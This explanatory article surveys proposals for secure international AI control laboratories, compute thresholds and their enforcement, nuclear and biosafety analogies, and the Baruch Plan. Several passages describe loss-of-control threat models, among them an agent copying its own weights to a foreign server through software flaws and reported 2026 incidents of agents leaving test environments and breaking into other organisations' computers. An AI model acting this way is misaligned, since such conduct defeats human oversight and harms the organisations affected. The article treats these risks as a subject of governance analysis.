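# International laboratories for AI control: security, oversight and release rules modelled on nuclear and high-containment biology laboratories

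## Why a secure international laboratory for AI has been proposed

An international laboratory for AI control is a proposed research institution where scientists would study the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems under heavy security until people know how to control them. Several states would own or oversee it, so it is also called a "joint laboratory". Supporters argue that researchers can only learn to control a very capable AI system by studying one, or something close to it. Building one may be too dangerous in the open, where others can copy it, or in a race, where companies and countries hurry to finish first. The proposals therefore borrow from nuclear weapons laboratories and from biosafety level 4 (BSL-4) laboratories, the strictest class, which handle deadly pathogens that mostly lack a vaccine or treatment.

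### Weights, training and compute

Such a laboratory would hold many computers and the files that make up AI systems. A modern AI system consists of its model weights, a very long list of numbers that determine its output for any given input. Developers start with random values and then train the model. A program feeds it a piece of text, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and moves on to the next piece. Training produces a working system without explaining how it works. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, the first full design for a joint laboratory, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) point out that some abilities of these "black boxes" are discovered only after millions of people have started using them.

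Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Specialists call this compute and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb, for models that use all their weights at every step, is six operations per weight per token (a word or part of a word). A model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One advanced AI chip, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 3,800 years to do this, and 50,000 chips would take about four weeks if none sat idle. The finished weights, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

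Training an advanced AI model takes a building full of chips, but anyone with a drive and some time alone with the files can copy the whole system. Hausenloy and colleagues want governments to regulate AI through compute because chips, unlike algorithms, are physical objects that inspectors can find. This is the reasoning behind a compute threshold, a limit on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training, above which special rules apply. They concede that the method weakens as better algorithms produce the same ability with less computation.

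The laboratory's scientists would work on AI control in the broad sense of keeping powerful AI systems doing what people intend and making sure that people can stop them. (Some specialists use the term only for safeguards that would hold even against a system that works to get around them.) The work matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own by running programs, using websites and sending messages.

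### Two dangers

Supporters of a joint laboratory worry that people will steal or misuse a powerful AI system. They also worry about loss of control, in which the system does something nobody intended and nobody manages to stop it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, named both risks in a January 2026 essay. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, the disasters he considers plausible include AI seizing power, autocratic states using AI for repression, and individuals making biological weapons.

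Theft and loss of control are separate dangers. A spy can steal the weights of a perfectly obedient model, and an agent can exploit a flaw in the software around it to copy its own weights to a server abroad even if every employee is loyal. One danger can also lead to the other, since a thief who runs a stolen model without the original safeguards may lose control of it. Guarding a model against theft and escape does not address Amodei's example of the repressive state, where the lawful owner is the one misusing the model.

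In *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023), its advice to a new British government body, the London AI company Conjecture argues that it is not enough for companies to test AI systems before release. Testers mostly prompt a model in many ways and watch what it does, so they find only the abilities they happen to draw out and cannot know how many they missed. Even if they find something alarming, the developer still has the trained model if the rules forbid only its release. It can leak, a spy can steal it, or the company can use it internally. On this argument, the danger begins during training, so the place where the model is trained must already be secure.

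Hausenloy and colleagues note that a direct internet connection and more compute make a system both more capable and easier to sell, so a company that limits either is at a competitive disadvantage, or "safety tax". They admit that there is little evidence so far for the safer designs they prefer. The case for taking AI development out of the market is therefore stronger than the case that the laboratory would succeed.

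The two dangers correspond roughly to the two older kinds of laboratory. A nuclear weapons laboratory mainly keeps outsiders from getting in. It holds plutonium, enriched uranium and the knowledge of how to make them into a bomb, and its guards worry about spies, thieves and disloyal staff. It also has to prevent radiation accidents, but plutonium will not leave on its own. A BSL-4 laboratory's main defences keep viruses from getting out. Fans keep the air pressure inside lower than outside so that any leak runs inward, filters clean the exhaust air, and everything that leaves is decontaminated first. These laboratories also lock their doors against thieves, but their everyday worry is that someone will carry a virus home without knowing it.

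An AI laboratory would have to protect the same system against theft, as nuclear facilities protect plutonium, and against escape, as high-containment biology laboratories contain viruses. A stocktaking can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but it would not reveal that a model's weights had been copied, because the originals stay in place. Unlike a virus, an AI agent can also test one exit after another and change its method when an attempt fails.

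Some measures serve both purposes. An air gap, the absence of any network connection to the outside, makes it harder for hackers to get in and for an agent to get out. Hausenloy and colleagues take the air gap from nuclear weapons systems, and cite the BSL-4 laboratory at the Wuhan Institute of Virology as an example of dividing staff into separate groups. Other measures serve one purpose at the expense of the other. Secrecy helps against spies, but it makes flaws in a containment system harder to find because fewer independent people can look for them. A laboratory that copied only the weapons model could be very well guarded but leave outsiders unable to tell whether the containment works.

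### What scholars have taken from the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history, strategy or institutions to draw lessons for AI. They cover four areas: the early years of the technology, strategy between rival powers, international bodies and treaties, and domestic safety regulation.

Toby Ord, a philosopher, studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He concluded that even if an AI project had security like that of Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main weapons laboratory, key ideas would leak, rivals would stay close behind, and the leading team would gain very little time for safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues, in their 2023 design, cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that secrets can be kept. They write that the US military hid its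 nature from 1942 to 1946, although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But while the American public learned of the bomb only in August 1945, Moscow had known for years. A laboratory that has to worry about hostile states should therefore plan for leaks, as Ord's study suggests.

The other standard warning is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for an international authority with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux argues that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe draw a more hopeful lesson from the same years, when the shock of the bomb briefly led governments to discuss ideas they would normally have dismissed as naive.

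Two findings from the work on strategy are directly relevant to a joint laboratory, although neither concerns one. Stafford and colleagues modelled technology races and found that investment in safety can increase the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. If that is right, a laboratory that publishes every safety technique it finds may speed up the race among developers elsewhere. Ding compared cases in which the United States shared, or failed to share, nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple devices were easier to share than complex ones, which required close technical cooperation and great trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI control looks like a complex technology in this sense, so sharing it would probably require similar cooperation and trust.

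The work on domestic regulation is the most optimistic of the four. Its recommendations include the nuclear industry's principle that the operator must show in advance that the risk stays below a set limit, so the regulator does not have to prove danger.

Hatz repeatedly finds the same differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software, whereas nuclear material is a physical substance. AI also develops much faster, and private companies lead it, whereas states controlled nuclear technology early on. Verification is harder for AI, and nothing has produced agreement about its risks comparable to the agreement after Hiroshima. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips roughly as governments control uranium, add that chips are harder to detect because they do not radiate, and that the release of trained weights has no nuclear parallel. Baker is more optimistic and thinks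 verification could become about as manageable as in nuclear arms control if inspectors concentrate on hardware and the methods are ready in time.

Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful despite all this, because it supplies a vocabulary for rivalry between powers, shows what to avoid, and makes bold proposals respectable enough to discuss. That seems fair, with two reservations. First, the review includes only works that aim to draw lessons from the nuclear domain, so writers who considered the analogy and rejected it are bound to be scarce in it. Second, a vocabulary is of limited help to someone who has to design a building, a vetting procedure or a review committee. That person needs nuclear arrangements to work for AI, so the differences between the two matter fully. Most of the 43 works also deal with treaties, agencies, deterrence and regulators. Few describe how a weapons laboratory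 works inside, and biosafety laboratories fall outside the review's scope.

### From Hogarth's Island to 2026

The idea of a single international AI project predates the current AI boom. *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos's survey of proposals for LawAI, notes that the researcher Daniel Dewey suggested a joint project with a monopoly on hazardous AI development, in the spirit of the Baruch Plan. Dewey conceded that the idea might be politically hopeless.

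Ian Hogarth brought the idea to a wider public in April 2023 with a *Financial Times* essay on the race to what it called God-like AI. Hogarth invests in AI start-ups and co-writes the annual State of AI Report. According to Longreads' short notice of the essay, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), it called for more research on the danger, cooperation between companies instead of competition, and some government oversight. The essay's most specific proposal was the "Island". In Conjecture's paraphrase, this would move research on powerful, autonomous AI systems from private firms to a highly secure facility with multinational backing and supervision. By the time Conjecture wrote this, in July, the British government had put Hogarth in charge of its new AI taskforce, with £100 million to spend.

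Conjecture called the Island a kind of "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory that a group of states runs jointly near Geneva. People use the label for nearly opposite plans, which causes some confusion. Philipp Slusallek's "CERN for AI", which LawAI also lists, is a very open institution whose participants share data and knowledge freely. Hogarth's Island would have CERN's multinational backing but not its openness.

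More detailed plans followed within months. In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al.) outlined four possible bodies, including an AI Safety Project that would bring leading researchers together to work on safety. The Project would have large computing resources and access to AI companies' models, but no monopoly on building advanced systems. In October, Hausenloy and colleagues published their design for a laboratory with the sole right to build the most advanced systems.

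Kaushik and Korda doubt that any big government project of this sort can work. They argue that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while AI safety researchers disagree about what safety means and how to achieve it. This is a good objection to a crash programme with a deadline, but a weaker one to the idea of a secure place to work. The biological comparison fits better here than the nuclear one, because a BSL-4 laboratory can house teams studying quite different questions under the same containment. Ho and colleagues warn that a joint project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that are building AI systems in the meantime.

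The idea returned with more urgency in 2026, after AI agents at several companies had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' computers, and heads of AI companies, including Amodei, had called for a slower pace. *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control* (Landymore, 2026) reported that some 400 scientists asked in October for an international body to set containment measures. Andrea Miotti, who wrote the 2023 design with two others, had already argued publicly for the restrictive half of that plan. His article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to ban superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence, without waiting for another warning.

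## What the laboratory may do and what is forbidden outside it

A joint laboratory can be exclusive, meaning that similar work is banned everywhere else, or it can work alongside AI companies with no special rights. An exclusive laboratory gains time because no competitor may overtake it, but it depends on governments to enforce the ban worldwide. A non-exclusive laboratory needs only money and members, and it either studies what companies have already built or tries to keep pace with them.

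### MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues call their laboratory the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though the term has no agreed definition. MAGIC would be exclusive (no one else would be allowed to develop advanced AI), focused on safety, highly secure, and collective, with many member states sharing the benefits.

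The proposal regulates AI training outside MAGIC through two compute thresholds. Above the "Frontier Threshold", developers must report their training runs to their government and accept closer monitoring and regular audits. Above the higher "Horizon Threshold", only MAGIC may train models. The proposal suggests 10²⁴ FLOP for the Horizon Threshold but gives no figure for the Frontier Threshold. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before.

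The laboratory would start with models about as capable as the best existing ones, which in 2023 meant OpenAI's GPT-4. MAGIC's researchers would change the design until people can understand how the model works and know the limits of its abilities, whereas a company would usually train a larger model next. One candidate design is "cognitive emulation", which imitates human reasoning to stay within predictable limits. Another is the "open agency" model, which separates the part of the system that models the world from the parts that plan and act. The first goal is a provably safe system that is no more capable than existing ones. If the researchers achieve this, they may slowly build stronger systems; otherwise, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

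The laboratory's products would follow a similar order, starting with single-purpose scientific tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Hoped-for benefits include medical advances such as a cure for cancer. General-purpose systems would come later, and only if the earlier products had proved safe enough.

Much depends on what "provably safe" means, which the authors do not define. Nobody has yet produced such a proof for a large language model. If the term is read strictly, MAGIC might never get past its first stage, and would then amount to a permanent ban combined with a research institute. If it is read more loosely, somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough, and critics doubt that anyone in that position would keep refusing approval.

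The MAGIC proposal has several acknowledged weaknesses. A single laboratory may make slower progress than many groups trying different things. Its discoveries could also be dangerous. For example, one way to make a system safer is to get the same ability from a smaller black box, with more of the work done by parts that people understand. Anyone who learned the technique could apply it to the largest existing models and build far more capable systems, so MAGIC would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. Inclusiveness also conflicts with security, and the proposed compromise is for many states to join the ban while few people join the most sensitive research. The proposal sets aside political feasibility, but describes a path in which the United States and a few other countries with most of the advanced AI industry first pass national bans and then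 turn them into a treaty.

### Other mandates

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes a treaty that sorts AI into four tiers by its risk to global safety. AI with negligible risk needs no common rules. If the risk is manageable, developers and users need a licence under common standards, which might include outside safety tests and protection of the weights against theft. Only an international laboratory may develop and run third-tier systems, whose risk is classed as "tolerable". Nobody, including the laboratory, may develop fourth-tier systems until better safeguards have lowered the risk.

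The third tier exists because competition tempts companies and countries to cut corners, and a single laboratory has no competitor. This laboratory would do safety research and also build and run powerful AI systems for the general good. A political council, advised by a technical agency, would have to approve each of these systems.

Under the proposal, how much risk to tolerate would be a political decision, guided by the standards of other dangerous industries. Nuclear regulators, for example, typically require the chance of severe core damage at a plant to be below one in 10,000 per year. A scientific commission would estimate the risk of each type of AI, and where experts disagree, regulators would use the most cautious reasonable estimate. Because nobody may develop a fourth-tier system, the commission has to assign a tier before training starts, but tests for dangerous abilities need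 a trained model. Until somebody solves this problem, the commission would have to rely on proxies such as training compute, and the tiers would in practice be compute thresholds again.

The 2024 paper describes two scenarios. In the first, AI advances slowly while control techniques improve rapidly, so the laboratory has little to do. In the second, AI advances quickly and nobody has found a reliable way to control it. Many systems are then allowed only in the laboratory, and even the laboratory refrains from training the strongest models it could. The second scenario is much closer to the situation in 2026.

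In *A Joint International AI Lab*, a later CIGI paper, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) compare an international laboratory with a purely national "AGI Manhattan Project" and model its governance and working procedures on BSL-4 laboratories. The laboratory would also have emergency plans for detecting and responding to global threats from advanced AI.

*A Narrow Path*, which Miotti published with others in October 2024, puts more weight on the ban. In the first of its three phases, countries pass laws that should keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, international institutions keep those measures from collapsing under rivalry between states. In the third, scientists work out how to build very powerful AI that stays under human control. The plan includes an international laboratory named GUARD. One reader on the forum where the plan appeared compared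 the core idea to a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors, and suggested that GUARD sell shares and access to its models to win over the industry. Those sales would bring back the commercial pressure that an exclusive laboratory is meant to avoid.

Other designs, including the AI Safety Project of Ho and colleagues, forbid nothing outside the laboratory. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes a "CERN for AI" that would arrange researchers' access to the leading companies' systems. Researchers could then compare the safety, bias and robustness of models from several companies, which no single company's laboratory could do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have volunteered to open their models to selected researchers, but Chatham House doubts that such promises mean much without a legal obligation. This version is the easiest to set up because no state has to give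 anything up, but it is also the weakest because its staff can study only what companies have already built and are willing to show.

Some international projects aim mainly to build powerful AI. Public AI (2025) proposes a public-private laboratory, modelled on the European aircraft maker Airbus, that would give countries such as Canada, Japan and the European states a place at the frontier beside the United States and China. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the two countries to back the world's best AI laboratory together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* focuses on a coalition of democracies, including the United States, that would sponsor and oversee the development of AGI and then superintelligence. A joint American and Chinese project might end a race, while a laboratory on the Airbus model would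 add a competitor to it.

| Proposal | What the laboratory does | What others may not do |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (2023) | Makes safe versions of existing models, then stronger ones | Train above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| AI Safety Project (2023) | Safety research with access to companies' models | No ban |
| CIGI's four tiers (2024) | Safety research; builds third-tier AI for shared benefit | Build third-tier or fourth-tier AI; build second-tier AI without a licence |
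| GUARD (2024) | International research under a long halt | Build superintelligence for 20 years |
| "CERN for AI" as broker | Arranges independent tests of companies' models | No ban |
| "Airbus for AI" (2025) | Builds a public rival to the leading companies | No ban |

### Enforcing a compute threshold

The FLOP used in a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the running time. Someone who knows how many chips a developer used and for how long can therefore estimate it without seeing any code or data. Hausenloy and colleagues want member states to begin with cloud companies, which rent computers to most AI developers. These companies already track the size of their customers' jobs for business reasons, so a government could order them to refuse any run above the limit.

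*Governing Through the Cloud* sets out this role in more detail. Cloud providers would keep records, verify what customers report and cut off those who break the rules. The paper cites as an example US Executive Order 14110, under which the government began to introduce record-keeping duties. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The paper describes international coordination as essential and warns that closer monitoring by providers intrudes on customers' confidentiality and privacy.

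This method has at least two gaps. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers and also develop AI, so they would be policing themselves. A developer could also split a training run between several providers, or train a model to just below the limit and let a partner continue from the saved weights. The limit therefore has to cover all the compute ever used to train a model, and providers have to share their records with each other.

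For these reasons the designs also restrict access to chips. MAGIC's member states would keep a directory of advanced AI chips and deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to states that stay outside the agreement or break it. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, points out that this is possible because the supply depends on so few companies. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced AI chips, only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines needed to print them, and the American firm NVIDIA supplies most of the leading designs. Large data centres are also hard to hide, since they use as much power as a small city. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025.

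Satellites help only with the largest sites, however, and much smaller ones can reach MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, 50,000 chips running continuously reach it in under six hours. A hundred such chips need about four months, but they fit into a few racks in an ordinary building, where no satellite image would reveal them. To enforce the limit, inspectors would have to know where nearly all the advanced chips are, including those in small groups.

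Some proposals build the controls into the chips. Anthony Aguirre's Keep the Future Human describes chips that stop once they have done the amount of computation a regulator has licensed. If each licence covers only a small amount, the regulator can shut down a model by withholding the next licence. The hardware could also cap a model's speed, or produce a cryptographic record of the code, data and amount of compute used to make it. Aguirre wants to limit the compute used to run finished models as well as to train them. A limit on training alone would leave a gap, because a model can often solve harder problems when it has more compute to run on.

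In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) combine measures of this kind into what they call a global Compute Pause Button. It would stop dangerous training runs by cutting off access to computing resources, which they describe as largely unregulated. Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024) concede that many of the technologies such a system needs still require significant research. A ban that has to start soon would depend mostly on records, export controls and inspections.

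### Why a fixed limit slips

Hausenloy and colleagues chose the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with the leading models of 2023 in mind, but those models had already exceeded it. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the limit, and that of the largest models of 2025 above 10²⁶ FLOP. Training the trillion-weight model in the introduction's example would take 120 times the limit. AI companies could keep running their existing models but could not lawfully train replacements of the same size.

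Better algorithms weaken a fixed compute limit over time. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After five years, it has fallen by a factor of 32. A developer who stays just under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP can then build what would have taken 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, which is more than the estimate for GPT-4. The same limit now permits the kind of system it was written to forbid. If the compute needed halves every eight months instead, the factor after five years is about 180.

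MAGIC proposes lowering the limit as algorithms improve. In the example, it would have to fall to about 3 × 10²² FLOP after five years to keep out the same abilities. A hundred chips could do that much computation in under four days, and three chips could do it in about four months. Inspectors who began with a few dozen companies would end up watching university departments and small offices. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips for the most advanced models. Inspectors would have so few actors to watch only while the limit stayed high. A government also could not recall a model that somebody had lawfully trained and published under an earlier, higher limit.

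The laboratory's own work could make this worse, because its researchers would be looking for ways to get the same ability from smaller black boxes, which usually need less compute. Every such method that leaks makes the limit outside the laboratory easier to get around. One critic of *A Narrow Path* considers this the main weakness of the approach, because watching large data centres does not stop people from improving algorithms. Miotti accepts the point and treats it as a reason to hurry, writing that within a few years building superintelligence might take so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible. If so, an exclusive laboratory has to learn how to control powerful AI before small groups can build it unnoticed.

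### One site or several

The main version of MAGIC is a single facility. The proposal also discusses a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, and cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for the idea. AI researchers already work on remote computers, so they do not all need to live in one place, and different teams would try different approaches.

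Having several laboratories that try different approaches matters more for AI control than for most big science projects because nobody knows which approach will work. A single laboratory with one director and one budget may choose the wrong one. A second laboratory can also check the first one's claims. The United States opened a second nuclear weapons design laboratory at Livermore in 1952, partly to give Los Alamos competition, and the two have since reviewed each other's work. High-containment biology is spread more widely, with dozens of BSL-4 laboratories in more than 20 countries.

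Each additional site that holds a model's weights makes their theft more likely. If each site has a 2% chance per year of losing the weights, and the sites fail independently, ten sites with the same model have about an 18% chance per year (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of at least one theft, which is enough to compromise the model. The risk is smaller if each site holds only its own models, but then the others cannot easily repeat its experiments. Two or three sites, with the most dangerous models at one of them, would probably bring most of the scientific gain, because the second independent team adds far more than the tenth.

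*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* gives another reason for having a few sites, which is to keep the international organisation running them from becoming a tyrant. That danger grows as a single site gains computing power. The paper would place most of the world's advanced computing power in a small number of secure facilities under this organisation. Member states could watch the work and halt it through shared off-switches or, in extreme cases, by intervening alone.

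*AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) goes further and argues for having no centre at all. In September 2026 the leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries called for compulsory tests before AI systems are released. They also proposed exploring a new international institution to set standards, support verification and convene states when AI passes certain levels of ability. Komaitis supports the testing but has doubts about the institution, and points to the internet, where separate bodies manage technical standards and addresses and coordinate with one another. The comparison works for expertise and testing, which improve when many people can contribute, but less well for storing dangerous models, because each additional site is another place they could be stolen from.

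### The objection that nobody can do the work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for two decades, wants a ban without such a laboratory. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They respond to the case for a joint project in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the book's website.

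They start from the fact that an international project needs a ban everywhere else, because otherwise it would not have time to do its work. They then ask what harm one shared research institute could do under such a ban. They answer that nobody has the technical ability to build superintelligence safely, and that cooperation does not provide it, just as a group of alchemists cannot turn lead into gold even if they all agree on the best plan.

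They then consider the laboratory's director, who might be an official who thinks that approving research is part of the job, or who wants medical advances to continue. Enthusiastic scientists would keep proposing stronger systems and guaranteeing that they were safe. To prevent disaster, the director would have to refuse every one of thousands of proposals, probably for decades. On this view, exempting an authorised laboratory defeats the ban, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would be just as deadly if it were built there.

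Yudkowsky and Soares cite two accidents from 1986 as evidence. The operators at Chernobyl went ahead with a safety test after three earlier attempts had failed, and NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays. In both cases, they argue, another postponement would have been embarrassing. They expect an AI laboratory to behave the same way after its safety test has failed three times. They add that they know more about machine intelligence than about institutions, and are less sure of this part of their argument.

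Their suggestion that three delays are about the human limit is not literally true. According to their own notes, the earlier Chernobyl attempts took place in 1982, 1984 and 1985, and one of Challenger's postponements came a month before the launch because another mission was running late. That mission, flown by the shuttle Columbia, was itself delayed more than three times, and its crew came home safely. Still, in both accidents officials went ahead under pressure to finish. If one wrong approval could be fatal for everyone, the argument holds even if a laboratory rarely behaves this way.

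Defenders can reply that the pressure depends on the laboratory's mandate. The example of the official who wants more medical advances fits MAGIC and CIGI's 2024 laboratory quite well, since both promise useful products as well as safety research. A laboratory that only studied AI systems and supplied no products would have fewer people waiting for its next success, but it would be harder to fund, and states would lose one of their main reasons for joining. The rules can also help. For instance, a failed test could lower the level of ability that the laboratory may work on, so that nobody can simply schedule another attempt.

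A second reply concerns how a ban would end. After an open letter in 2025 called for a halt to superintelligence, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it, the Marketing AI Institute reports. A ban that lasts until someone has that proof therefore seems to require an approved place to build it. Ball meant this as a criticism, because governments, which already have armies and police, would then also control the most powerful technology. But it is also a problem for MIRI, because without such a place the ban is in effect permanent, and Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should eventually build smarter-than-human AI. They suggest investing first in making adult humans more intelligent, though they say people can support the ban without accepting this suggestion.

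MIRI's alternative is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training with FLOP thresholds. Because the parties do not trust each other, they would track AI chips and verify how the chips are used. The draft also restricts dangerous research, which addresses the cause of the slippage, since better algorithms come from research. People could keep using current AI applications. The halt would last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk, so Ball's question applies to it too.

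Under such a treaty, scientists could presumably still study many of today's models, so the dispute is mostly about experiments on stronger ones. It turns on whether what researchers learn from weaker systems also holds for stronger ones. If it does, the ban may be enough, and a laboratory for stronger systems adds little. Otherwise, researchers have to work with something close to the dangerous system itself, and MIRI's objection applies in full.

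The case for a laboratory is strongest for studying systems that already exist and are too dangerous to study in the open. Miotti gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company held back from wide release in April 2026 because of its skill at cyberattacks. A secure place to study such a model makes sense even during a complete halt, and the laboratory would not need permission to build anything stronger. The case is much weaker for a laboratory meant to work up to superintelligence, as MAGIC eventually might.

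### The ban without the laboratory

Miotti has moved closer to MIRI's position. In the June 2026 article, Miotti argues that no technical solution is in sight for controlling AI far more capable than people, so countries should forbid superintelligence at home and agree on a treaty with verification. If an outsider tried to build it, the members could respond with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. The article doesn't mention MAGIC or GUARD. By September Miotti was calling for an immediate prohibition. This may be a change of priorities more than of mind, since the 2024 plan already put the ban first and the science later. But the public campaign is now for a prohibition and no longer includes the laboratory.

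Some lawmakers want to ban superintelligent AI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September on bills in the United States and Britain. More than 70 members of the British Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Alex Sobel's bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

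The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders, defines the AI it forbids by its traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has those traits. Lawmakers can avoid this argument by defining the ban by compute, because inspectors can count chips and the hours they run, but they would have to revise the compute limit every time algorithms improve.

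## Who owns the laboratory and who votes

One state can in practice control a laboratory with forty member states if it holds most of the votes or has the computers on its soil. Governments faced this problem in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. It offered, on conditions, to hand the technology to an international owner, but the Soviet Union refused. The plan still matters for AI because it contains a step-by-step argument that inspectors would not be enough.

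### The Atomic Development Authority

In January 1946 the US secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study the control of atomic energy, and the committee gave most of the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos during the war, and three men from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. The result is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

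In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explain why they abandoned, after a few weeks of study, their initial idea that countries would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check. Uranium for power stations and uranium for bombs pass through mostly the same mines, plants and reactors, so an inspector who finds a working reactor learns little about what its owner intends. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question people of every rank as well as read the meters, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The group expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone.

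They also expected inspectors to fall behind. Inspectors cannot search effectively for a factory that works on an unfamiliar principle, and the scientists most likely to discover that principle first would not be attracted to a policing job. Suspicion would make things worse, since a country that doubts its neighbour's promise has good reason to start its own secret programme.

The consultants therefore wanted an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, to own the dangerous part of the industry. It would control the world's uranium and thorium and run the refineries, the separation plants and the large reactors. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or enriched uranium, and building the weapon. Countries and companies could do the rest, including medical work with radioactive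 tracers and research with small reactors, some of it under licence.

Ownership changes what counts as a violation. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine breaks the rules as soon as it opens, so inspectors don't have to prove that somebody means to misuse the uranium, as they do when countries may mine it for peaceful purposes. An exclusive AI laboratory would have the same advantage. Any training run above the compute threshold outside the laboratory would be a violation, whereas if companies could train large models for approved purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each model can do and what the company wants it for.

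The Authority would also do research, even on atomic explosives, because the consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move with each discovery, and thought only an agency that learned of discoveries first could redraw it. Its engineers would also visit licensed reactors to give advice, and would notice more than a formal inspector could. The consultants' reasoning is probably the best argument from 1946 for giving an AI treaty its own laboratory, because officials who enforce a ban without studying the most capable systems may not recognise a new way around it.

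A country could still seize the Authority's plants. The consultants thought an international guard force could be "little more than a token" against the host country's army. They proposed to spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one government took what was on its territory, the others would have similar facilities on theirs. A seizure would also warn the other countries. The consultants estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs from it.

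The plan depended on two technical assumptions. The first was that nobody could make a bomb without uranium. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. The second was that the Authority could "denature" its fuel, so that it would run a power reactor but not readily make a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that denaturing turned out to be technically impossible, so the many national power reactors that the plan treated as safe were never as safe as it needed them to be.

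Both assumptions have counterparts in AI. Advanced chips are today's counterpart to uranium, though better algorithms are gradually making AI less dependent on them. The closest counterpart to denatured fuel is a published model whose developer has trained out its dangerous abilities, but other people can often restore them with some further training.

### What Baruch changed

Barnard and colleagues left the voting rules to later negotiations. They suggested only that a United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, should oversee the Authority much as committees of the US Congress oversee government agencies. Bernard Baruch, a financier, proposed the missing rules. President Truman had appointed him American representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission in March 1946, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman soon regretted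 the appointment.

Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, told the commission on 14 June that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". The speech kept the Authority but altered the terms:

- No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a country that broke the agreement.
- Violators would face swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack.
- A survey of raw materials would come first, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium before the United States gave up anything comparable.
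- Private companies would take over much of the mining and refining.

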